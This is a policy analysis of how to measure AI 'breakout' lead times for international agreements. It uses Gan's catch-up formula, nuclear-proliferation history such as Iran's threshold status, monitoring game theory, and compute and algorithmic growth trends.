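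Stealing a model's weights is a much more abrupt change, because the thief reaches the leader's level as soon as it can run the model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. A careful calculation might therefore give two lead times for a capable state, one based on its own best model and one based on the best model it could plausibly steal. A worst-case measure would use the second unless there was good evidence that the leader's security worked.

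Stealing a model's weights doesn't give the thief more chips, and it may not convey everything the leader's staff know about training the next model. So theft changes the thief's starting level more than its speed of progress.

### Gan's catch-up formula

A working paper by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, covers one part of this calculation, the catch-up time. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and takes responsibility for the result.

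Several of the paper's illustrative inputs come from the AI Futures Project, including the 18 months at full speed, a follower four to eight months behind, and a catch-up time of roughly 12 months. Gan therefore assumed the 12 months rather than deriving it from the model.

The formula uses three quantities:

- G is the gap in capability at the moment the leader stops.
- a is the amount of capability the follower gains each month through its own research.
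- δ (delta) is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month through diffusion, such as by copying published methods or distilling the leader's models.

The follower's speed is a + δG, where G is the remaining gap. Each month, its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap (a) and diffusion closes a fixed share of what remains (δ), so the follower slows down as the gap narrows.

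To find when the gap reaches zero, add a/δ to it. The gap shrinks at a speed of a + δ × gap, so this larger quantity shrinks at the constant rate δ, in the same way that a radioactive material decays. It begins at G + a/δ, and the follower has caught up when it has fallen to a/δ. If T* is the number of months this takes, then

e^(δT*) = (G + a/δ) ÷ (a/δ) = 1 + δG/a

and taking logarithms gives

T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

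Suppose both countries have been gaining one point of capability a month and the leader stops when it is six points ahead, which is a raw lead of six months. Suppose also that, of the one point the follower gains each month, 0.8 comes from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. Then δ is 0.8 ÷ 6, or about 0.133, and δG/a is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. The catch-up time is 7.5 × ln 5, or about 12 months.

The follower takes just under four months to cover the first three points and more than eight to cover the last three. When one point remains, it is gaining about a third of a point a month.

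If none of its progress came from diffusion, the follower would gain a full point a month by itself and would carry on at that speed after the leader stopped. It would catch up in six months. The same raw lead gives very different catch-up times in between:

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion | Catch-up time for a six-month raw lead |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 months |
| 20% | 6.7 months |
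| 50% | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 12.1 months |
| 90% | 15.4 months |
| 95% | 18.9 months |

These figures assume that the follower's own research proceeds at a constant pace. In Gan's full model, that pace rises as compute grows and AI models improve, and the result matches the 12 months when the diffusion share is 81%.

### Why a lead on a chart is not a lead time

A chart of test scores over time shows the raw lead. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a widely used index and finds the earliest closed model that matched it. By this method, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026. yaroslavvb notes that this is the gap at a given level of capability, not the distance to the frontier. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model by then scored 60.

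Such a chart records how long ago the leader passed a certain point under the conditions of that time, whereas a lead time depends on what the follower can do from now on. The raw lead understates the time needed if the follower has mostly been copying, and can overstate it if the follower has as many chips as the leader. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind, with the leader's compute and no diffusion, would catch up in 4.4 months, because it would have more computing power than the leader had when it covered the same ground.

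This also suggests that a rollback might achieve little against a well-equipped violator. If governments deleted six months of progress but left the leading companies their chips and staff, a company that cheated could regain the lost ground in about 4.4 months on Gan's assumptions. The company might recover even faster, because its researchers would remember what had worked.

A leader that merely slows down can lose lead time without being overtaken, and a government that watched only whether it was still ahead would miss the loss. Suppose the leader in the earlier example slows from one point a month to half a point. The follower's own research adds only 0.2 points a month, so it can't pass the leader while the leader keeps up that pace. But while the gap is wide, diffusion raises the follower's total gain above half a point a month, so the gap shrinks until the two are moving at the same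 rate, with the leader 2.25 points ahead. If the leader then stopped completely, the follower would catch up in about seven months, compared with 12 before the slowdown.

### How much of a follower's progress comes from copying?

The diffusion share has a large effect on catch-up time, but nobody can determine it from a chart of scores. A follower that does excellent research and one that mostly copies could have identical scores. Their scores would diverge only after the leader stopped.

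Gan infers the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion by working backwards from the assumed catch-up time. If catching up takes 12 months, a raw lead of four months implies a share of 94%, six months implies 80%, and eight months implies 58%. All three fall within the range the AI Futures Project suggested. Gan states that the model implies this share and that nobody has measured it directly. Because the 80% is derived from the 12-month catch-up time, citing it as evidence for that time would be circular.

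The fit requires the follower's own research to run at about 13% of the leader's pace, which is hard to accept for a large country. Gan says 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce that pace. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips and equally productive researchers would run at about 32%. Gan also reports variants with stronger followers and the same six-month lag. A follower working at 27% of the leader's pace catches up in 9.1 months, and one working at 42% catches up in 7.6. So for a follower with a tenth of the chips, eight or nine months looks more consistent with the rest of the model than 12. Followers may get less out of each chip than leaders do, but that would need evidence.

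A follower's strengths and weaknesses could give some evidence about copying. In 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models, and distillation, which means training on another model's answers, may explain why. A distilled model might learn little about tasks that the original refuses to do. If that is the reason, copying brings followers close to the leader on everyday work but leaves them further behind on some dangerous tasks. A single test can't distinguish this from other explanations, such as that the company never tried to make its model good at hacking.

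Better estimates would help governments choose between policies. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, which might represent tighter limits on chips, lengthens catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5 months. Halving the rate of diffusion, which might represent better security for the leader's methods, lengthens it to 14.9 months. The comparison leaves out each policy's cost and feasibility, and it would change if the true diffusion share were 50%.

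### From the leader's level to the dangerous one

Catch-up time ends when the follower reaches the leader, but a lead time to an AI threshold has to continue to the dangerous level, which may be much further away. The table applies Gan's equation and parameters to both end points. It assumes that the leader has stopped at the Automated Coder level, except where the leader is the violator. It also assumes that compute doubles every six months, except in the last row. Gan reports the 12, 4.4 and 18 month figures, and the others come from putting different inputs into the same equation.

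| Actor and route | End point | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, mostly copying | Leader's level | 12 months |
| Follower six months behind, with the leader's compute and no copying | Leader's level | 4.4 months |
| Follower six months behind, mostly copying | Top-expert level | 48 months |
| The same follower, after stealing the leader's weights | Top-expert level | 47 months |
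| Leader, with half its compute on capability research | Top-expert level | 18 months |
| Leader, with all its compute on capability research | Top-expert level | 14 months |
| Secret project with the leader's model and 1.5% of its research compute | Top-expert level | 48 months |
| The same secret project, with no new chips | Top-expert level | More than 21 years |

These calculations show how much the lead time changes under one set of assumptions about research, depending on who is cheating and what they are trying to build, but they are not forecasts.

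In the rows on theft, stealing the weights saves the follower the whole 12 months it would have needed to reach the leader's present level, but the follower reaches the top-expert level only about one month earlier. The months it saves come at the beginning, when it has the least computing power, and it still has to do the rest of the research at its own slow pace. The theft would be a disaster to somebody who feared what the leader's present model could do, but it would hardly change the estimate of somebody who feared only the top-expert system. This conclusion depends on the follower being as weak a researcher as Gan's fit implies.

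The secret project needs four years if its compute grows as fast as everyone else's, and more than 21 years if it has only the chips it hid at the start. The AI Futures Project's estimate of over a decade falls between these, though it comes from a different model and may use a different end point. Anyone who publishes a lead time for a hidden project should therefore specify whether the project can obtain new chips.

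## What does the measure assume about what actors want?

Breakout time assumes that an actor has decided to reach the dangerous level and that nothing will deter it. Few countries have behaved that way with nuclear weapons. Most of those that came close to a bomb stopped before building one or reversed course, and their interest in one depended on the threats they faced. Planning for the worst can still make sense, because intentions are hard to see and can change quickly. But a standard that assumes an intention to cheat can rule out agreements under which nobody would gain by cheating.

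The measure makes five assumptions about intent:

- The actor has decided to cross the threshold.
- It acts as one, with leaders, officials and scientists all pursuing the same goal.
- It accepts any cost, including sanctions or war.
- Its wish to cross doesn't depend on the rule or on what other actors do.
- It crosses on purpose.

### Countries that stopped short

According to Levite and Dalton, about thirty states explored acquiring nuclear weapons, or at least the ability to build them quickly, between the 1950s and the 1980s. India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea went on to build them, and outsiders assume that Israel did too. Most of the states that approached the threshold went no further or reversed course. Brazil prepared two shafts for test explosions but never carried out a test. Japan has had many of the necessary capabilities since the 1970s and could probably build weapons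 within months, but there is little public evidence that it has active plans to do so. For about fifty years, Japan's short lead time has not been a sign that it was about to build a bomb.

Countries with the same breakout time can want different things. Levite and Dalton use "latency" for a capability that a country builds up unintentionally, as a by-product of civilian or other military work. "Hedging" means deliberately keeping the option of a bomb open. A country can also treat the threshold itself as the goal, as Taiwanese officials did in the 1970s and 1980s. Even a country that eventually builds weapons may wait a long time. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but probably didn't start making weapons until the late 1980s or early 1990s.

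This record doesn't prove that the danger was small. Other governments halted Iraq's programme, and they have so far halted Iran's. Some of the countries that turned back may have done so because other governments were watching their capabilities and pressing them to stop. Nobody knows how many would have gone ahead if left alone.

### What Iran's leaders wanted

After 2019, Iran's breakout time fell from about a year to days, but US intelligence agencies saw no decision to build a bomb. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026, Texas National Security Review) gives the most detailed account of Iran's thinking in the following years. Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst on Iran, relies on public statements, press reports and conversations with officials, so his conclusions about what Iranian leaders believed are inferences.

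In October 2023, Iran could make the material for a first bomb within weeks. Around March 2024, US and Israeli intelligence detected Iranian scientists doing computer modelling, explosives work and metallurgical research that could help build a weapon. US officials said this would narrow the gaps in Iran's knowledge, but wasn't a renewed weapons programme and didn't indicate a decision to build a bomb. In late 2024 or early 2025, Iran reportedly began to explore a cruder device that it could finish sooner. For at least twenty months before Israel attacked in June 2025, Iran could have made the material within weeks, but US and Israeli agencies still assessed at the time of the attack that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not approved a bomb.

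Iran's leaders took different public positions on nuclear weapons during this period. In January 2024 the head of its atomic energy organisation said that Iran had already achieved deterrence without a weapon. In April the general responsible for protecting the nuclear sites warned that Israeli attacks on them, or even threats to attack, could lead Iran to reconsider its nuclear policy. That October, 39 of the 290 members of parliament called for a change in defence doctrine, by which they meant building nuclear weapons. That same month the head of the atomic energy organisation stressed how many steps it would take to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brewer thinks some of the threats were deliberate signals and others uncoordinated. US agencies reported in January 2025 that pressure was growing on Khamenei to restart the weapons programme he had halted in 2003.

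Scientists and leaders can also disagree about what is possible. Levite and Dalton note that Iraqi nuclear scientists promised Saddam Hussein faster progress than was technically feasible. A leader who believes such a promise may start a dash that can't succeed in time, while one who distrusts it may never start.

International pressure and the risk of a military attack also led Iran to halt its covert programme in 2003. Brewer argues that in 2024 the fear of detection again made its leaders hesitate, because they doubted that they could finish a bomb before Israel and the United States intervened. They chose quiet research over an open dash for a bomb. Political scientist Vipin Narang distinguishes countries that "sprint" openly for a bomb from those that "hide" a secret programme or "hedge". Breakout time describes a sprint, which suits a country that cares more about speed than about being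 caught.

### When the wish depends on other people

Iran's interest in a bomb changed as its enemies acted. Brewer argues that until about the spring of 2024, its leaders saw the ability to build one as an advantage. Israel then killed much of the leadership of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally outside its borders, and destroyed Iranian air defences and missile-production equipment. The nuclear option became more important to Iran because it had fewer other ways to protect itself. Iran toned down its public threats but continued its weapons research.

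Breakout time captured little of this change, because Iran was already weeks from having enough material for a weapon and the new work was on the weapon itself. The measure also did not reflect evidence that Iran still wanted to avoid a confrontation. Between January and March 2024, partly in response to private warnings from Western officials, Iran slightly reduced its stock of 60% enriched uranium for the first time, but the reduction was too small to affect its breakout time.

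Enforcement can therefore change the intention that the measure treats as fixed. Suppose a government sabotages a rival's data centres and adds six months to the rival's breakout time. If the attack also convinces the rival that it won't be safe without the forbidden system, the risk could rise despite the longer breakout time. Brewer describes a similar cycle in Iran, where the military superiority of Israel and the United States deterred a dash for the bomb but also gave Iran more reason to prepare for one.

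A strict rule may also deter some states from joining. Levite and Dalton explain that the negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty believed some states would give up nuclear weapons only if they could still build them in an emergency. The treaty lets members withdraw at ninety days' notice and doesn't ban stockpiles of bomb-usable material. A treaty that guaranteed a long breakout time would have been safer among its members, but fewer states might have joined. Governments negotiating a limit on AI could face the same choice.

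### The case for planning on capability

The Iranian case also supports ignoring intent. The United States and Israel had extremely good intelligence on Iran but still had trouble agreeing on what it meant. In June 2025 President Trump publicly dismissed his intelligence chief's testimony that Iran was not building a weapon. Most governments that want to monitor a rival's AI programme will know much less about that rival's leaders than Israel knew about Iran's. It is also easier for leaders to lie about what they want than to hide a large data centre.

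Intentions can also change faster than equipment, as Iran's view of its nuclear programme did within about a year. If an agreement allows a country a short lead time because its present leaders are cautious, it may be too late to renegotiate once they are replaced, since their successors would have to give up an option they already have.

Knowing that an actor hasn't decided to cross the threshold is also less useful the closer the actor is to it. An intelligence service that takes three months to discover a country's decision leaves plenty of time to respond if the country then needs two years, but it will find out too late if the country needs only six weeks. Brewer makes a related point about Iran, whose capability was so advanced that doubts about its intent could seem to decision-makers like "a distinction without a difference".

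A capability limit can also affect intent. A leader who would have to spend a year in full view of hostile governments has less reason to try than one who could finish in two weeks. Mistaking a dangerous actor for a harmless one is worse than the reverse, because it could cause an irreversible catastrophe, whereas the reverse wastes money and delays useful technology.

These are good reasons to limit capability in advance, but weaker reasons to use force, or to restart an AI race, as soon as a lead time falls below some number. Israel attacked Iran at least twenty months after Iran's breakout time dropped to weeks, and Brewer attributes the timing to Iran's weapons research, its expected missile production, its weakened defences and a US president willing to approve the attack. A government that treated breakout time as the trigger would have gone to war much earlier, against a country that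 had not decided to build a bomb.

Assuming the worst can also lead observers to misread caution as aggression. In April 2024, after firing missiles and drones at Israel, Iran closed its nuclear sites to inspectors for a day, apparently because it expected Israel to strike the sites. Brewer notes that other governments could have taken the closure for the start of a breakout.

### How likely is an attempt?

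The risk from an actor depends on how likely it is to try as well as on how fast it can go. A simple estimate multiplies the chance of an attempt by the chance that the attempt succeeds before anyone can respond. The numbers here are invented:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | 3 months | 12 months |
| Chance of an attempt in a year | 1% | 20% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds before a response | 80% | 25% |
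| Chance of a successful breakout in a year | 0.8% | 5% |

Country A looks four times as dangerous as Country B if we compare only their breakout times. But Country B is about six times as dangerous as Country A once we account for how likely each is to make an attempt, so inspectors with a limited budget should probably spend most of it on Country B.

A defender of breakout time could reply that nobody knows the chance of an attempt to within a factor of ten. If A's true chance of an attempt were 10%, its risk would be 8%, and it would be the more dangerous country after all. The chances of attempt and success are also connected, since seeing that they would probably succeed might make Country A's leaders more likely to try.

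Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model this connection for secret nuclear programmes. They score the technologies that help a country build a bomb in secret, including AI and 3D printing, separately from those that help inspectors find it. The detection technologies start at 50 points and the violator's at 20. The violator's technologies improve continuously, while detection improves in occasional jumps.

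Their model starts with 0.05 attempts a year, or one every twenty years. They get this rate by assuming that about ten advanced countries without nuclear weapons each have a 0.5% chance of starting a secret programme in any year. As a check, they count four secret programmes that came to light between 1991 and 2024. Leaving out the two that began before 1991 gives about 0.06 a year. This check includes only discovered programmes, so the true rate could be higher.

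The model multiplies the rate of attempts by the chance that an attempt escapes detection, then sums the result over ten years. The rate of attempts stays fixed in one version, while in another it rises to as much as four times its starting value as detection falls far behind.

| Doubling time of the technologies that help a violator | Expected undetected attempts in ten years, fixed rate | Expected undetected attempts in ten years, rising rate |
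|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 1.44 |

In the fastest scenario, the chance of at least one undetected attempt rises from 33% to 76% when countries respond to their improved odds. The assumption about intent also changes the estimated value of better detection. If the rate of attempts is fixed, a large, early investment in detection looks almost worthless in this scenario, reducing the expected number of undetected attempts from 0.40 to 0.39. If the rate can rise, the same investment reduces that number from 1.44 to 0.90, mainly because fewer countries try.

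The figures deserve little weight. Allison and Herzog say that they chose the parameters behind the rising rate for plausibility and did not derive them from precedent. Their model also leaves out alliances and regional rivalries, which affect whether a country wants a bomb at all. They report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their formula seems to imply a reduction of only about 6%. Still, it is hard to dispute that countries make more attempts when they expect to get away with them. This gives some support to capability measures, because a short lead time is itself a reason to expect more attempts.

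### How much monitoring does an agreement need?

Gan's model of an AI pause includes a game in which a country cheats only if it expects to gain. A leader and a follower have agreed to pause, and each can keep to the agreement or secretly continue. Each country values the possible outcomes as follows:

| Outcome for the country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances and the other country does not respond in time | 3.2 |
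| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries advance | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other country advances | 0.6 |

Gan calculates these values from assumed inputs. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which goes entirely to a country that advances while the other pauses and is otherwise split equally. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation, in which both pause, is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country. A successful breakout, in which only one advances, is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2, to the country that advances.

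Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so they end up in a race worth 1.0 to each. With monitoring, a country that is caught in time gets only 1.0, because its rival restarts. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which means that p must be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%.

Inspectors discover cheating at random times, at an average rate of m findings a month. Over a response window of w months, the chance of at least one finding is 1 − e^(−mw). At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, and in the game the leader can restart immediately, so w is 12. A 32% chance of detection then requires about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

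Both countries must also accept the inspections. Each loses 27 × m from them and gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056, findings a month. Since 0.032 is below this limit, the agreement can work.

A planner who assumes the worst would reject it. If the violator has already decided to cheat, deterrence is irrelevant, and a breakout succeeds 68% of the time under this level of monitoring. Reducing that to 5% requires e^(−12m) to equal 0.05, which takes about 0.25 findings a month. The inspections would cost each country about 6.7, more than four times what it gains from cooperating. Even the most intensive monitoring the two countries would pay for leaves a breakout with a 51% chance of success.

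The gap between the two standards persists as growing computing power shortens the response window.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Findings a month needed to hold a breakout's success to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | 0.35 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 0.42 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.52 |

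The monitoring needed for deterrence exceeds the 0.056 limit after 18.9 months. The agreement was never acceptable by the worst-case standard, so the two countries would race from the start. In the game, a race has a 40% chance of catastrophe, and a pause has a 10% chance. Insisting on near-certain protection from cheating could therefore leave both countries in more danger.

But the incentive standard requires knowledge of intent, which breakout time was meant to make unnecessary. If the violator valued an unanswered breakout at 4.0 instead of 3.2, deterring it would take a 50% chance of detection and 0.058 findings a month, slightly more than either country would accept. Negotiators could easily misjudge a foreign government's priorities by that much. A pause can also fail when both governments have the assumed priorities, because in the game a country that expects its rival to cheat does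 better by cheating too.

How long an agreement lasts also depends on what the countries want, even if their chips and models stay the same. With equal prospects in a race, the agreement lasts 18.9 months. If the leader would gain 60% of strategic control, the follower has less to gain from keeping the pause, and the agreement lasts only 2.9 months. Safety work can make cheating less attractive. In one agreement Gan considers, the follower also commits to match the leader's safety research, which reduces the assumed chance of a catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. This extends the agreement to 25.5 months without changing anyone's lead time.

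The response window also depends on what the other country wants. In the basic game, restarting after a discovery is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6, so a threat to restart is believable. But some of the scenarios behind the paper put the chance of a catastrophe in a race at 80%. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than join a race, so it might not respond even if an inspector discovered a violation with months to spare, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

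The game also assumes that the follower gains something valuable by overtaking the paused leader. It may not, since the leader in this scenario can still reach the top-expert level first after the pause. Gan acknowledges that if only arriving first mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive. The game would then overstate the temptation to break out and the amount of monitoring needed. If the follower could do lasting harm with a temporary lead, for example through a cyber attack, overtaking would be a reasonable end point.

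### Companies that cross without deciding to

An AI company could reach a dangerous capability without anyone there deciding to break out. Allison and Herzog point out that companies train general-purpose models to be good at mathematics, coding and science because those skills sell. A model built to automate spreadsheets or discover drugs may then also be able to help design the explosives in a nuclear weapon. In nuclear terms this is closer to latency than to hedging, since the company didn't set out to acquire the dangerous capability.

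Accidental crossings could be much more common than deliberate ones. Suppose an agreement limits models to a score of 60 out of 100, and ten companies each train one model a year that they expect to score 55. If one model in six scores at least six points higher than expected, there is an 84% chance that at least one company exceeds the limit in a given year. A model that scores 61 may be far below the dangerous level, but inspectors would have to deal with a violation in most years even if every company was honest.

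A lack of bad intent is also less reassuring in AI than in the nuclear case. A civilian enrichment plant that runs normally for twenty years never produces weapons-grade uranium, whereas a leading AI company may well reach the dangerous level through its ordinary work. For such a company, the worst-case assumption shortens the estimate from Gan's equation by only about four months, from 18 to 14. The assumption matters much more for a company that has stopped at the permitted level and intends to stay there.

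If a company doesn't plan to cross the threshold, lead time can't be measured from the day it decides to do so. It has to be measured from the capability of the company's latest model, and regulators need to know how much capability the next training run could add. Deterrence won't help much with an unintended crossing, although the prospect of a penalty may make a company more careful. A safety margin below the threshold would help, as would tests during training and a duty to stop when a model improves faster than expected.

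Intent matters again once the company discovers what it has built, because it can then delete the model, lock it away or start using it. If reporting the model means losing it while competitors keep theirs, the company has a reason to stay silent. Inspectors would probably hear about more accidents if the rule were lenient towards companies that reported them promptly.

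## What does the measure assume about how fast actors can go?

A lead time for AI depends on an assumed rate of progress, which nobody can measure in advance. An analyst has to project it from past trends, adjust it for the actor's chips and staff, and guess whether it will change. Actual progress can therefore be faster than even a "worst case" estimate assumes. The same data can give a lead time of 1.7 or 3.7 years, and a project with few chips could take many times longer than either.

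### Three doubling times from one set of data

A common measure of AI capability is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the horizon for a 50% success rate, mainly on software tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, every 131 days since 2023 and every 196 days since 2019.

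Suppose an agreement permits models with a time horizon of 16 hours and sets the danger point at 2,000 hours, about one working year. That is a 125-fold increase, or just under seven doublings. The table also includes a lower danger point of 167 hours, about one working month.

| Trend used | Doubling time | From 16 to 167 hours | From 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months | 1.7 years |
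| Since 2023 | 131 days | 15 months | 2.5 years |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 22 months | 3.7 years |

These figures are only an illustration. The calculation covers a range above 16 hours, where METR warns that measurements with its current tasks are unreliable. Nobody has established that danger begins at 167 or 2,000 hours either. A model might help somebody make a biological weapon long before it could work alone for a year.

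An error in the starting level matters much less here than an error in the rate. If the best permitted model really has a horizon of 8 hours, the actor needs one more doubling, which adds about three to six months. If the doubling time is twice as long as the analyst thought, the whole lead time doubles.

A cautious analyst would probably use 89 days. But future progress could be faster than the fastest past rate, and that rate doesn't describe any particular violator. METR's trend follows the best models from any company, during a period when the leading companies were rapidly adding chips. A country that broke an agreement would have only its own resources.

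### How fast is a small secret project?

In one branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, a Chinese covert project has the computing power of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, and roughly half of that is used for AI research. The covert project therefore has about one two-hundredth of the world's AI research compute.

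How much slower that makes the project depends on the research elasticity. At an elasticity of one half, the project is slower by a factor of the square root of 200, so a year of progress at the world's pace would take it about 14 years. At an elasticity of one, the same progress would take 200 years. At 0.7, which seems no less plausible, it would take 41 years.

Gan assumes an elasticity of one half and does not estimate it from data. A single elasticity may also be a poor guide to such a large difference in scale. Some experiments may need more chips than a small project owns, so the project can't run them even slowly.

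The speed penalty is smaller when the covert project is compared with a single company, because no company has all the world's research chips. If the leading company had a fifth of them, the covert project would have one fortieth of that company's compute and, at an elasticity of one half, would be about six times slower. An analyst who knows how fast the leading company moves should use this smaller penalty.

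These figures leave out diffusion, the spread of algorithms from other developers, which would speed up the covert project. The more research the rest of the world publishes, the less its shortage of chips will hold the covert project back. The AI Futures Project would therefore prefer legitimate developers to raise capability by adding compute rather than by finding better algorithms, because a covert project can copy algorithms but not chips.

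### Does progress speed up as it nears the danger?

AI models already help to build their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff moved from chatbots that wrote short code snippets to agents that write and edit entire files. If each new model makes research faster, then each successive step towards a dangerous capability takes less time, and a limit set four fifths of the way there leaves much less than a fifth of the original lead time.

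Gan's equation includes this effect. It multiplies the productivity of research, which rises as models improve, by the compute devoted to research, raised to the power of the elasticity. Gan assumes that, with the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the top-expert level as at the Automated Coder level. Compute also doubles every six months. Removing each of these sources of growth, while keeping the same starting speed, gives very different times for a leading developer to get from one level to the other:

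| What speeds research up | Time to the top-expert level |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81 months |
| More compute only | 30 months |
| Better models only | 32 months |
| Both | 18 months |

An analyst could measure the developer's present speed perfectly, project it forward in a straight line, and get 81 months instead of 18.

The equation also shows how much lead time is lost by setting a higher limit. Starting with the same chips in each case, a developer would need 18 months from the bottom of the scale, 11.5 months from a quarter of the way up, 6.3 months from halfway and 2.5 months from three quarters. A limit at halfway therefore preserves about a third of the lead time, compared with half if progress were steady. A developer that had reached halfway at full speed would need only about three months for the rest, because it would have added chips along the way.

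All of this assumes that better models greatly speed up research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the feedback between better models and faster research is strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or compute. It describes two opposing effects. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same compute, and the model then helps find further improvements. But each improvement also tends to make the next one harder to find.

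Which effect is stronger depends on the total response. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the output of new improvements by more than 1%, progress accelerates without any extra inputs. If it raises that output by only 0.8%, the percentage growth rate falls and the acceleration fades. Studies of older industries, from farming to semiconductors, find a response well below 1%. AI might be different because the product can help with the research.

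Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much engineers gain from AI, they calculate a figure of about 9% since coding agents appeared. If the gains compound, the eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 would roughly double research productivity at 9% a point and triple it at 15%. On this estimate, doubling productivity over those eight points isn't enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding new improvements.

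This is more reassuring about a secret project than about an open dash. The 15% threshold applies when compute and human labour stay fixed, which is roughly the position of a project that can't buy chips without being noticed. A company that continues to add chips can keep speeding up even if the feedback is too weak to sustain itself.

The estimate also casts doubt on Gan's assumption, since Gan's developer would speed up tenfold even with a constant number of chips. The two may still be consistent, because Gan's scale starts at the Automated Coder, while the 9% comes from experience with weaker models. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the figure has been rising. A developer violating an agreement that froze models near today's level would therefore progress more slowly than one violating an agreement that froze them at the Automated Coder.

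The 9% figure deserves little confidence. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose", describe it as a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most uncertain part is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, which is also what a lead time depends on most.

Cunningham and colleagues list several shortages that could interrupt an acceleration after it begins: human researchers, data, and compute for experiments, training, and running the AI models that do the research. A violator with an excellent stolen model might still have too few chips to test the model's ideas. But if the shortage is of human judgement, a better model could remove it, and the violator would suddenly move faster than its record suggested.

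An acceleration might also be narrow, with AI systems becoming much better at optimising AI research without improving equally at other work. This would shorten the lead time if the agreement's danger point is fully automated AI research, but might shorten it very little if the danger point is help with biological weapons.

### Chips accumulate during a pause

Lead time can fall every month during a pause even if every model is frozen, as Gan's shrinking catch-up times show. A country that starts cheating after complying for a year has the same distance to cover as on the first day, but twice the capacity for its own research.

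Gan's main example is a weak follower that gets most of its progress by copying. A follower that does more of its own research leaves less time to respond, and the time shrinks faster in proportion. Gan gives the following catch-up times for followers that all start six months behind:

| Follower | Cheats at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% of its progress from copying | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
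| 61% from copying | 9.1 months | 5.9 months | 3.6 months |
| 41% from copying | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| Same compute as the leader, no copying | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

Copying yields less as the gap closes, while the follower's own research grows with every new chip.

Catch-up time doesn't help when two countries have equally capable models, because a violator is ahead as soon as it starts. Somebody has to decide how large a lead would be decisive. Gan considers a lead equal to the progress made in the first 12 months at full speed. A violator needs 12 months to gain that lead if it starts when the pause begins, 7.0 months if it starts one year into the pause, and 3.9 months if it starts two years in.

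Compute may be growing slightly more slowly than Gan assumes. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, citing Epoch AI, reports that the world's total AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that rate, under Gan's formula for equal rivals, the violator would need 7.5 months after one year and 4.5 after two. The extra weeks would help inspectors, but the time the violator needs would still fall almost as steeply as it does at Gan's assumed rate.

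The decline makes a fixed deadline for inspectors unreliable. Suppose a treaty requires them to find any violation within a year, because a violator needed 12 months to overtake the leader when the parties signed it. A follower starts cheating one year into a two-year pause and overtakes the leader 8.6 months later. If inspectors find the project in the tenth month after the cheating began, they meet the treaty's deadline, but the follower is already ahead.

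An agreement could slow or stop the decline in lead time by limiting new chips as well as new models. The effect may be modest on the first day. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises the initial catch-up time only from 12 months to 13.3. The effect would be larger later in the pause, because the missing growth would accumulate. If a treaty limits models but not chip production, its original lead time will probably go out of date.

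### Algorithms improve too

A violator can also speed up without more chips if somebody finds a way to use existing chips better. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency by the training compute needed to reach a given capability level. One of their measures is the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, at predicting text. Algorithmic progress cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, an average of about 2.5-fold a year.

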